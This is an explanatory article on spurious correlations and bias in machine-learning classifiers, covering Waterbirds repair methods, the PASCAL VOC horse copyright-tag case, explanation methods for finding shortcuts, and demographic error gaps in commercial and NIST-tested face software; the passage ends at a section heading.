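*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on four datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Most of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than group DRO, and when only weak regularisation was allowed, it lost 1.5 points while reweighting lost 12. (The paper's table lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water, as do Kirichenko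 and colleagues, but Waterbirds' creators make clear that the smallest group is waterbirds on land.)

Idrissi and colleagues' more important result is that knowing the groups when choosing between trained models mattered more than which training method they used. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. These losses are larger than the 7-point gap between ordinary training and the best method.

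### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' grey-background test suggests a repair that takes less computation. If an ordinary network already recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight, changing how the network combines what it has detected may be enough. In their method, called deep feature reweighting, they trained a network normally on the skewed data, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set with groups of equal size, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. They fitted the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the results.

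On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The table puts this beside the results from the other two studies.

| Study | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| | Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Ordinary training | – | 85.5% |
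| | Reweighting | – | 87.6% |
| | Subsampling | – | 89.1% |
| | Group DRO | – | 87.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| | Last layer retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training ranges from 63.7% to 85.5% across studies, probably in large part because the teams tuned it differently. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. Last-layer retraining also had a data advantage, because its balanced set came from the Waterbirds validation images, which are split evenly between backgrounds and should contain more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set.

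Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the fault lies in how the last layer weights features, not in the features themselves. This seems to hold for Waterbirds, but it fits poorly with Tsoy's finding of damage throughout the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

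Their 2025 study shows how this can happen. In a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign training images include a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37% in test images where Le and colleagues had inserted one. After they retrained the last layer on balanced data, the figures were 75% and 51%. Accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, thus rose by 14 points, but the gap between the two groups widened from 20 points to 24. The new layer seems mainly to have made the model more likely to classify any lesion as malignant, since accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%. Some of the network's units responded to the lesion in some pictures and to the patch in others, so no choice of weights in the last layer can separate the two.

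### Matching against balancing

All of these methods aim to do well on every group, which can conflict with matching the training data to use.

Real waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses their habitat as its example of a world-induced correlation. Suppose 95% of the birds a model is given in use appear on the background that suits them, as in the Waterbirds training set. The training set then already matches use, so every importance weight q/p equals 1 and training on matched data is the same as ordinary training. A model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, but wrong about every bird out of its habitat. It would still have higher average accuracy than a model that ignored the background and recognised 93% of birds in every group.

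The background is useful under these conditions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the regression setting it analyses, there is a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious cue and its test loss. This implies that relying on the cue can improve performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Recognising birds is a different task, but measured accuracies also suggest that the background helps in such cases.

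Take the models that Le and colleagues trained with 5% and with 50% of birds on the unusual background, and keep landbirds and waterbirds in the same proportion as in Waterbirds. Weighting the accuracies of the four groups by their shares in use gives these averages:

| Birds out of their habitat in use | Model trained with 5% | Model trained with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 83.9% | 94.6% |

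Each model does better on average in conditions that match its training. If 5% of birds in real use are out of their habitat, the matched model makes about 420 mistakes per 10,000 birds and the balanced model about 550. The matched model misclassifies about 150 of the 500 birds that are out of their habitat, and the balanced model only about 25. But on the other 9,500 birds, the balanced model makes about 520 mistakes, compared with about 270 for the matched model.

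The two models are equally accurate when about 10% of the birds encountered in use are out of their habitat. The figure is rough because the published accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, but it shows that a small change in conditions can remove the matched model's advantage. Matching the training data to real use is the better choice for an engineer who expects stable conditions and cares equally about every mistake. If mistakes on unusual birds matter more, or if the mix may change, it is better to balance the data.

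If the training data matched real use, the engineer could at least rule out a mismatch between them as the reason the model fails to recognise waterbirds on land. But the engineer would first have to notice the failure, and would have no reason to look for it after seeing only the average accuracy of 96%.

### When group labels or counterexamples are scarce

Most results on Waterbirds come from unusually good conditions. The researchers know which cue is spurious, they have labelled it in every image, and their validation set contains many birds on the wrong background. A validation set that held a fifth of the images and was as skewed as the training data would include only about 14 waterbirds on land, so each misclassified bird would lower the measured accuracy on that group by 7 points.

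In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, under harsher conditions, with scarce data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool, which sorts images by the parts that influenced the model's decision.

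Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images so that the model's answer changes, then adds the altered images to the training data. This supplies some of the missing counterexamples without needing group labels. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be useful.

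The study's negative findings matter more for anyone hoping to apply these repairs. The automated tool identified groups poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe, and labelling by hand is often impractical. Choosing settings, the step that mattered most in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, also became unreliable because the validation set contained so few exceptions.

An engineer may also know some of the groups and miss others. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note that group DRO has no direct control over a group nobody has labelled. They prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or group DRO can settle on a model that does worse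 than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show that this happens to every omitted group, or how large the harm is.

The paper's own method, MARLA, uses no group labels in training. It finds the images or records for which an ordinary model gives the right answer a low probability, then slightly corrects the model's output in the directions where these cases cluster. When tuning also used no group information, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ordinary training by 6.1 points on a set of intensive-care records but by only 0.9 on a registry of heart patients, where several established methods for protecting rare groups did substantially worse than ordinary training.

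## A photographer's tag that stood for a horse

The researchers who made Waterbirds put its spurious cue there themselves, but a spurious cue in an ordinary photo collection can go unnoticed for years. PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, was long a standard test for classifiers of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small copyright tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed that one classifier relied mainly on this tag to recognise horses. They say the tag went undetected for almost a decade.

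They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the edge patterns in several regions of a picture and weighs up the summaries, with a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The deep network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1 out of 100 against 60.0. On horses, however, the two were almost level, with the deep network at 81.6 and the Fisher vector model at 80.5. The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so the Fisher vector model's high score on horses did not reveal the problem.

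### Passing the answer back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's score for an answer among the pixels of the picture. It starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit in a network gets its input from units in the layer before, and the method shares out the unit's relevance in proportion to what each of them contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 5, and three earlier units supplied 60%, 30% and 10% of its input, they receive 3, 1.5 and 0.5. In symbols,

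R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, z_ij is what unit i contributed to it, and the sum over k covers every unit that fed unit j. A unit that fed several later units adds up its shares. At the end every pixel has a number, and the numbers add up to the original score. Displayed as colours, they form a heatmap. Pixels that counted against the answer have negative numbers.

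The heatmap of a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector model.

The researchers then edited pictures to check this. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly classified the car as not a horse, but classified it as a horse when they added the tag. Pfungst had also tested Clever Hans both by removing the cue and by supplying it.

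These edits show the effect on individual pictures. Across the test set, the Fisher vector model also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, but the deep network did not.

The same model recognised boats by the water in the lower half of the picture. When the researchers gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it classified it as "aeroplane". The photographer's tag is a sampling-induced cue, since it comes from where the collectors found their pictures, whereas water under boats is world-induced.

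Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the models used the tag. The Fisher vector model summarises parts of the picture separately, which makes it easy to learn that something in a particular corner predicts the answer. The deep network had already learned what many animals look like from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. Both reasons are plausible, but they fine-tuned the deep network on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC and trained the other model on the 2007 edition, so the difference might also come from the photographs.

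### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one at a time takes too long, and a person may miss a pattern that shows up only across many of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps automatically. They shrank each heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid of numbers and linked it to the heatmaps most like it. A standard calculation on these links gives numbers called eigenvalues, and how many of them are close to zero indicates how many well-separated groups there are.

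The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other features of horse shows. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they did not find these groups. The tag covers few pixels and barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmap of a model that relies on it.

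Clustering also exposed a flaw in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space around wide ones by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as a cue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

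A person still has to look at each group and decide whether its cue is legitimate.

### The tank story and a deliberately bad classifier

People often illustrate this kind of failure with a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until someone realises that it has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographer took the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

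The tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected contradictory versions going back to 1992. The network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones in some versions and real tanks from plywood ones in others, and the cue it learns may be the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. Branwen and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years without finding one. Branwen thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had designed their training data to avoid the problem.

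The PASCAL VOC case is a better example, because anyone can look at the photographs and repeat the test with the tag.

Branwen also found a real experiment that had changed in the retelling. A 2017 article said that a neural network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves had accidentally learned to detect snow instead. In the article's source, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to do this on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

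Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Afterwards the students saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to approximate the classifier's behaviour around one input.

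| Of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations probably helped, but the test was easy. Snow is plainly visible, and the two mistakes were strong clues, since 12 students had thought of the background before seeing any explanation. The study also had no group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking longer about the question.

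Another experiment in the same paper used a fault that was already in the data. In a well-known collection of online discussions, classifiers can tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by message headers and authors' names. A classifier trained on this collection was 94.0% accurate on other posts from it, but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The researchers also recruited people online who were not experts in machine learning, and most of them chose the better classifier after reading explanations of both.

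### Skin photographs

An explanation can also highlight the right object without making clear how it affects the network's answer. Inserting a coloured patch into Le and colleagues' skin photographs pushed the network's answer towards "benign". *Patchnet* (2017) describes another network trained on skin photographs, for which a heatmap method called Grad-CAM highlighted bandages beside benign lesions as signs of malignancy, the opposite of the patch's effect.

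The two networks may really have differed. But a heatmap alone can't show whether a bandage makes the answer "malignant" more likely, which can be tested by adding or removing one. The evidence of a shortcut is therefore stronger for the coloured patches than for the bandages.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The main objection to relying on explanations is that they may work only for people who already suspect the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in three collections of images: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, the model had to estimate the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, and the tag appeared on those of children before puberty.

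The researchers first checked that their faulty models used the cue. They took pictures that a model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the model's answer switched to that class. They counted a model as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then tried six methods: four that make heatmaps, one called TCAV that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has chosen, and one that finds the training examples that most influenced an answer.

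They scored heatmaps by their similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate, and anything over 0.75 as high. Faulty models' heatmaps scored 0.65–0.81 when the cue was the tag in the hand X-rays and 0.13–0.21 when it was the blur. A blurred background has no distinct object for a heatmap to highlight.

Heatmaps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put tags on hand X-rays and gave them to models that ignored the tags, the heatmaps still scored 0.46–0.61, and 0.73–0.81 for dogs. Someone who saw one of these heatmaps could easily conclude that the model depended on the tag. TCAV was less prone to this error and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user thought to test for them. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as finger joints, did not reveal the problem.

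A fault is hardest for a user to detect when the available pictures lack the cue the model relies on. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on such pictures, and concluded that the methods could not reliably expose the fault. Their results are less clear than that, because the two models' heatmaps did look different for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32–0.42 in the tag experiments. In practice, though, an engineer has no sound model for comparison, and would not guess from a strange heatmap of an untagged hand that the cue was a hospital tag.

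The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told half the groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
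| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and had concept scores decided against the faulty model. Explanations made people who had not been told about the cues somewhat more doubtful, with a median of 3 instead of 4. But one-point differences may not mean much, because people who knew about the cues but had no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

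This is good evidence against expecting someone to find an unknown fault from a few heatmaps. It is weaker evidence against Lapuschkin and colleagues' approach, because relevance propagation was not among the four heatmap methods and people looked at explanations individually, not in clusters. Clustering found the blue bands around the aeroplanes, a cue that nobody had suspected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

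### Searching for cues automatically

Software can suggest cues that people would not think to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used it this way in *UNMASK* for text classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they trained on the sentence pairs in MNLI.

A newer language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps the patterns that accompany one label unusually often, if the link also appears in a separate part of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.

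GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove each remaining pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label has not changed. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls significantly, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut.

Ten patterns reached this stage on MNLI. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. A search of the data alone would have ranked this pattern as a serious problem.

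The rewriting is an imperfect experiment. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct label. Removing a pattern can also change other things about a sentence, and when patterns occur together the program removes them together, so it may overstate the effect of each. It also misses cues, such as topic or style, that can't be expressed in simple code, much as heatmaps missed the blurred background.

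On film reviews, the test found that BERT used none of the 13 word patterns that could be checked. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, because words such as "awful" are legitimate evidence of a bad review. But a rewrite that keeps the review negative will often replace "awful" with another negative word, and then the probability would hardly change whether or not BERT relied on "awful". The result therefore only weakly supports the method.

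The discovered patterns can also replace the group labels that many repairs need. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to retrain BERT's last layer to recognise toxic online comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with handmade labels.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. The paper's program silences parts of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier's answer. Six audio-language models describe those moments, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur across recordings. The program keeps a description if at least three of the six models agree on it.

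Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent, and the program named that sound for three of them, such as "laughter" for the applause classifier and "male speech" for the car classifier. For birds recorded in wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to find out what the sound was.

Bolaños and colleagues confirmed the shortcuts by comparing different recordings with and without the accompanying sound, instead of editing the same recordings. The bird classifier scored 0.89 on recordings with wind and 0.71 on recordings without it. But a classifier trained without wind also scored higher on the windy recordings, 0.85 against 0.76, so those recordings may have been easier, and the wind shortcut might explain only part of the first classifier's drop.

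Automated searches of images often have the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds cues with SpurLens, a search method by Hosseini and colleagues. SpurLens compares a model's behaviour on different photographs, some with stronger evidence of a cue than others. This is a good way to find candidate cues. But to confirm that a model relies on a road to recognise a fire hydrant, for example, someone would have to edit out the road and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

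### From the cue to its source in the data

Matching the training data to the test data did not help anyone find the tag, because the test photographs had it too. The clearest demonstration of the tag's effect was a picture of a sports car with a tag from a horse photograph, a combination the collection would be unlikely to contain.

An intervention can confirm that a model uses a cue, but an engineer still has to find out why the cue was in the data, which tests on the finished model can't reveal. Lapuschkin and colleagues went back to the photographs and found that the tagged ones came from a single website about horses. For patterns in MNLI such as the link between "never" and contradiction, Ravuru and Srivastava cite earlier research that attributes them to how crowd workers produced and labelled the sentences.

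The right fix depends on where the cue came from. An engineer who knew only about the tag might crop it out of every picture and retrain the model. But many of the other horse photographs came from horse shows, and the Fisher vector model already used hurdles as a cue, so the retrained model might well rely on hurdles even more. An engineer who also knew how the collectors had found their pictures would have a reason to add photographs of horses in fields and stables.

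## Face datasets with too few dark-skinned women

What a dataset leaves out can cause a model to make errors, as can extra cues like the photographer's tag in the horse pictures. If few of the faces in a training set belong to dark-skinned women, mistakes on them barely affect the average error, as with the waterbirds on land. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products and found errors that fit this explanation.

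The products labelled faces as male or female, a task called gender classification. Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person. The error rates in *Gender Shades* therefore don't measure how often face recognition would pick out the wrong woman.

### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two collections that researchers used to test face software. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, was meant to be geographically diverse, and Adience was made for classifying age and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru classified each person's skin as one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker.

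Both collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers made a more balanced one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It has portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type.

| Share of people | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
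| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

IJB-A included 500 people, only 22 of them darker-skinned women. A product that misclassified all 22 and nobody else would have been 95.6% accurate on the dataset.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the new portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The portraits should have been easy, since most of the politicians faced the camera in reasonable light.

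| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled "female" that belonged to men. Its figures only fit together if the error rate is instead the share of each group that the product misclassified, so the paper seems to have swapped two labels.)

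Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people tested and accounted for well over half of each product's errors. An older benchmark, IJB-A, would have made this hard to see. If Microsoft's product kept its error rate for each group but was tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

### What the audit could say about causes

A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a likely cause of the errors, but nobody measured it, because none of the three companies' documentation said what data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru could only send pictures to finished products, so they couldn't change the training data and retrain the network, as Le and colleagues could with their mix of birds.

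Picture quality might have explained the difference in results between lighter and darker skin, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. South Africa's portraits made it possible to check this, since they were comparable in resolution to the European ones, had consistent lighting and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On these 437 portraits, the products misclassified 24–36% of darker-skinned women, at most 6% of darker-skinned men, and no lighter-skinned women.

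This is fairly good evidence that picture quality isn't the main cause. But only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and a product with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one-in-four chance of making no mistakes on a group that small.

The errors also went mostly in one direction. Face++ labelled about 93 of the 271 darker-skinned women in the full set as men, but only about two of the 318 darker-skinned men as women. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone can't have been the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the products' training data may have had too few examples of the facial shapes or gender presentations common among the darker-skinned people tested.

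A badly placed threshold could produce the same pattern. A classifier typically estimates how likely a face is to be female, and its maker decides how high that estimate must be for the product to label the face "female". If the estimates for darker-skinned women were usually slightly too low, a lower threshold would correct many of the errors without new training data. Outsiders could not test this, because Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was lowest for darker-skinned women, but offered no way to change the threshold.

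### The audit a year later

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test, run on the same benchmark in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by between 5.7 and 8.3. Since Microsoft's product had misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, its new rate can't have been much above 3%.

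Both audits used the same portraits, so the earlier errors were not an unavoidable result of how dark skin was photographed. The improvement tells us less about training data, because a new version of a product can have new data, a new network and a new threshold all at once. Raji and Buolamwini also examined the companies' public responses, but these can't separate the effects of changes made together. The companies also knew which benchmark had exposed the errors and could have tuned their products to do well on it.

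Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%. These error rates suggest that public criticism led the first three companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017, so we don't know whether they had also improved.

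### Training on equal numbers of men and women

To find out how training data affect a model's behaviour, researchers have to train their own models and change only the data. Albiero and colleagues did this to study sex differences in face recognition, which has usually been less accurate for women.

A recognition network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the software compares two lists to produce a similarity score. It declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match when two pictures of the same person score below it. Both errors are rarer when same-person scores are far from different-person scores. Researchers often measure this separation as

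d′ = (mean same-person score − mean different-person score) / √((v₁ + v₂) / 2)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two sets of scores.

*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero et al., 2020) examined a face matcher trained on a collection that was only about 27% female. Albiero and colleagues made subsets of this collection and a second one, each with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of pictures of each sex, and trained a network on each subset. On one set of test pictures, the difference between men and women in d′, a measure of how well same-person and different-person scores are separated, became smaller. With both networks, however, these two sets of scores remained closer together for women than for men.

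Albiero and colleagues then varied the proportions across seven training sets in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020). Their main hypothesis was that more data on one sex would improve accuracy for that sex, and that balanced data would give similar accuracy for both. The review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) gives the results for five proportions, all with the same number of people and pictures. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that each network recognised in MORPH, a standard test collection, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

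| Men's share of training data | White men | White women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |
| 25% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| 100% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |

The mix of men and women in the training data affects error rates, but an equal mix did not make them equal. A network trained without men missed about 9% of pairs of white men, and one trained without women missed about 5% of pairs of white women. The network trained on half men and half women missed 2.55% of pairs of white women and 0.76% of pairs of white men. It also missed 1.56% of pairs of African American women and 0.28% of pairs of African American men.

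Of the five networks, the one trained on 75% women had the smallest gap between the sexes, mostly because it did worse on men. It recognised a smaller share of pairs of white men than the balanced network did (0.65 percentage points lower) and a slightly larger share of pairs of white women (0.12 points higher). Changes of a few tenths of a point may also be noise, since accuracy on African American women falls and then rises as the share of men in the training data increases. On a third test group, people photographed at Notre Dame, nearly every result was above 99.8%, so there was almost no gap.

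The balanced networks helped trace the cause of the gap, as matched data should, even though they did not fully close it. Albiero and colleagues had equalised both the people and the pictures, so unequal numbers could not explain the gap that remained. They could then look for other causes, for instance in the test pictures or in real differences between faces.

In a similar result for race, *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) found that training only on African faces led to less bias than training on a racially balanced set. Mixed sets that over-represented African faces also produced more equitable models. Less bias here means smaller differences between groups, which does not necessarily mean better recognition for any of them, as the results for 75% women show.

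Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding more pictures of people already in the dataset, instead of new people, could raise accuracy for all racial groups. A dataset with equal numbers of pictures for each race may have many people of one race photographed a few times each and fewer people of another photographed often. Anyone who claims a face dataset is balanced therefore has to say whether they counted people or pictures.

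### Exposure, picture quality and thresholds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its web page on differences between groups, *FRTE Demographics*, explains why the two kinds of error can have different causes.

False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. A camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Buolamwini and Gebru note that camera makers often choose default settings that suit lighter skin. More varied training data may make a network more accurate on such pictures, but it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

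False match rates can differ between groups even when every picture is excellent. According to NIST, this happens when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another, possibly because the first group was under-represented in the training data. An engineer who sees too many false non-matches in one group should therefore check the cameras first, while too many false matches on good portraits would be a better reason to suspect the training data.

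NIST measures false matches and false non-matches on different pictures. For false matches, it uses pairs of high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For false non-matches, it compares medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits, so those results include the effects of ordinary airport cameras.

Using one threshold for everyone can give groups very different false match rates. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, shows results for an algorithm from the developer Innovatrics. The threshold was supposed to allow three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. When the algorithm compared men aged 20–35 with other men from the same country, the rates were:

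| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Kenya | about 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | about 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm was thus about 15 times as likely to falsely match two Ghanaian men as two Polish men. Raising the threshold would reduce this risk, but the algorithm would then fail to recognise more people from every country. It falsely matched Polish men with Ghanaian men in only around one in a million comparisons. The risk that a search wrongly picks someone out therefore depends on both their own face and who else is in the database.

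These results are consistent with developers training on too few West African and South-East Asian faces, but they can't confirm it, because NIST tests each algorithm as a black box, comparing its outputs without examining its training data.

Some differences have a more obvious physical cause. Grother also gives miss rates for a Clearview AI algorithm that searched for people in a database of 1.6 million. The algorithm generally missed fewer men than women, but the opposite was true for people who had entered the database as young teenagers. Ten years later, it missed 22.3% of the men and 15.5% of the women. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so a photograph of a boy at 14 may not look much like him at 24.

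The size of demographic differences varies a lot between developers' algorithms, which suggests that large differences are not inevitable. NIST (2019) found high false positive rates for certain groups in searches of an FBI database, but some algorithms did not produce them, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. However, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the gaps as persistent even as different developers moved to the top of NIST's rankings.

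### Live facial recognition in Essex

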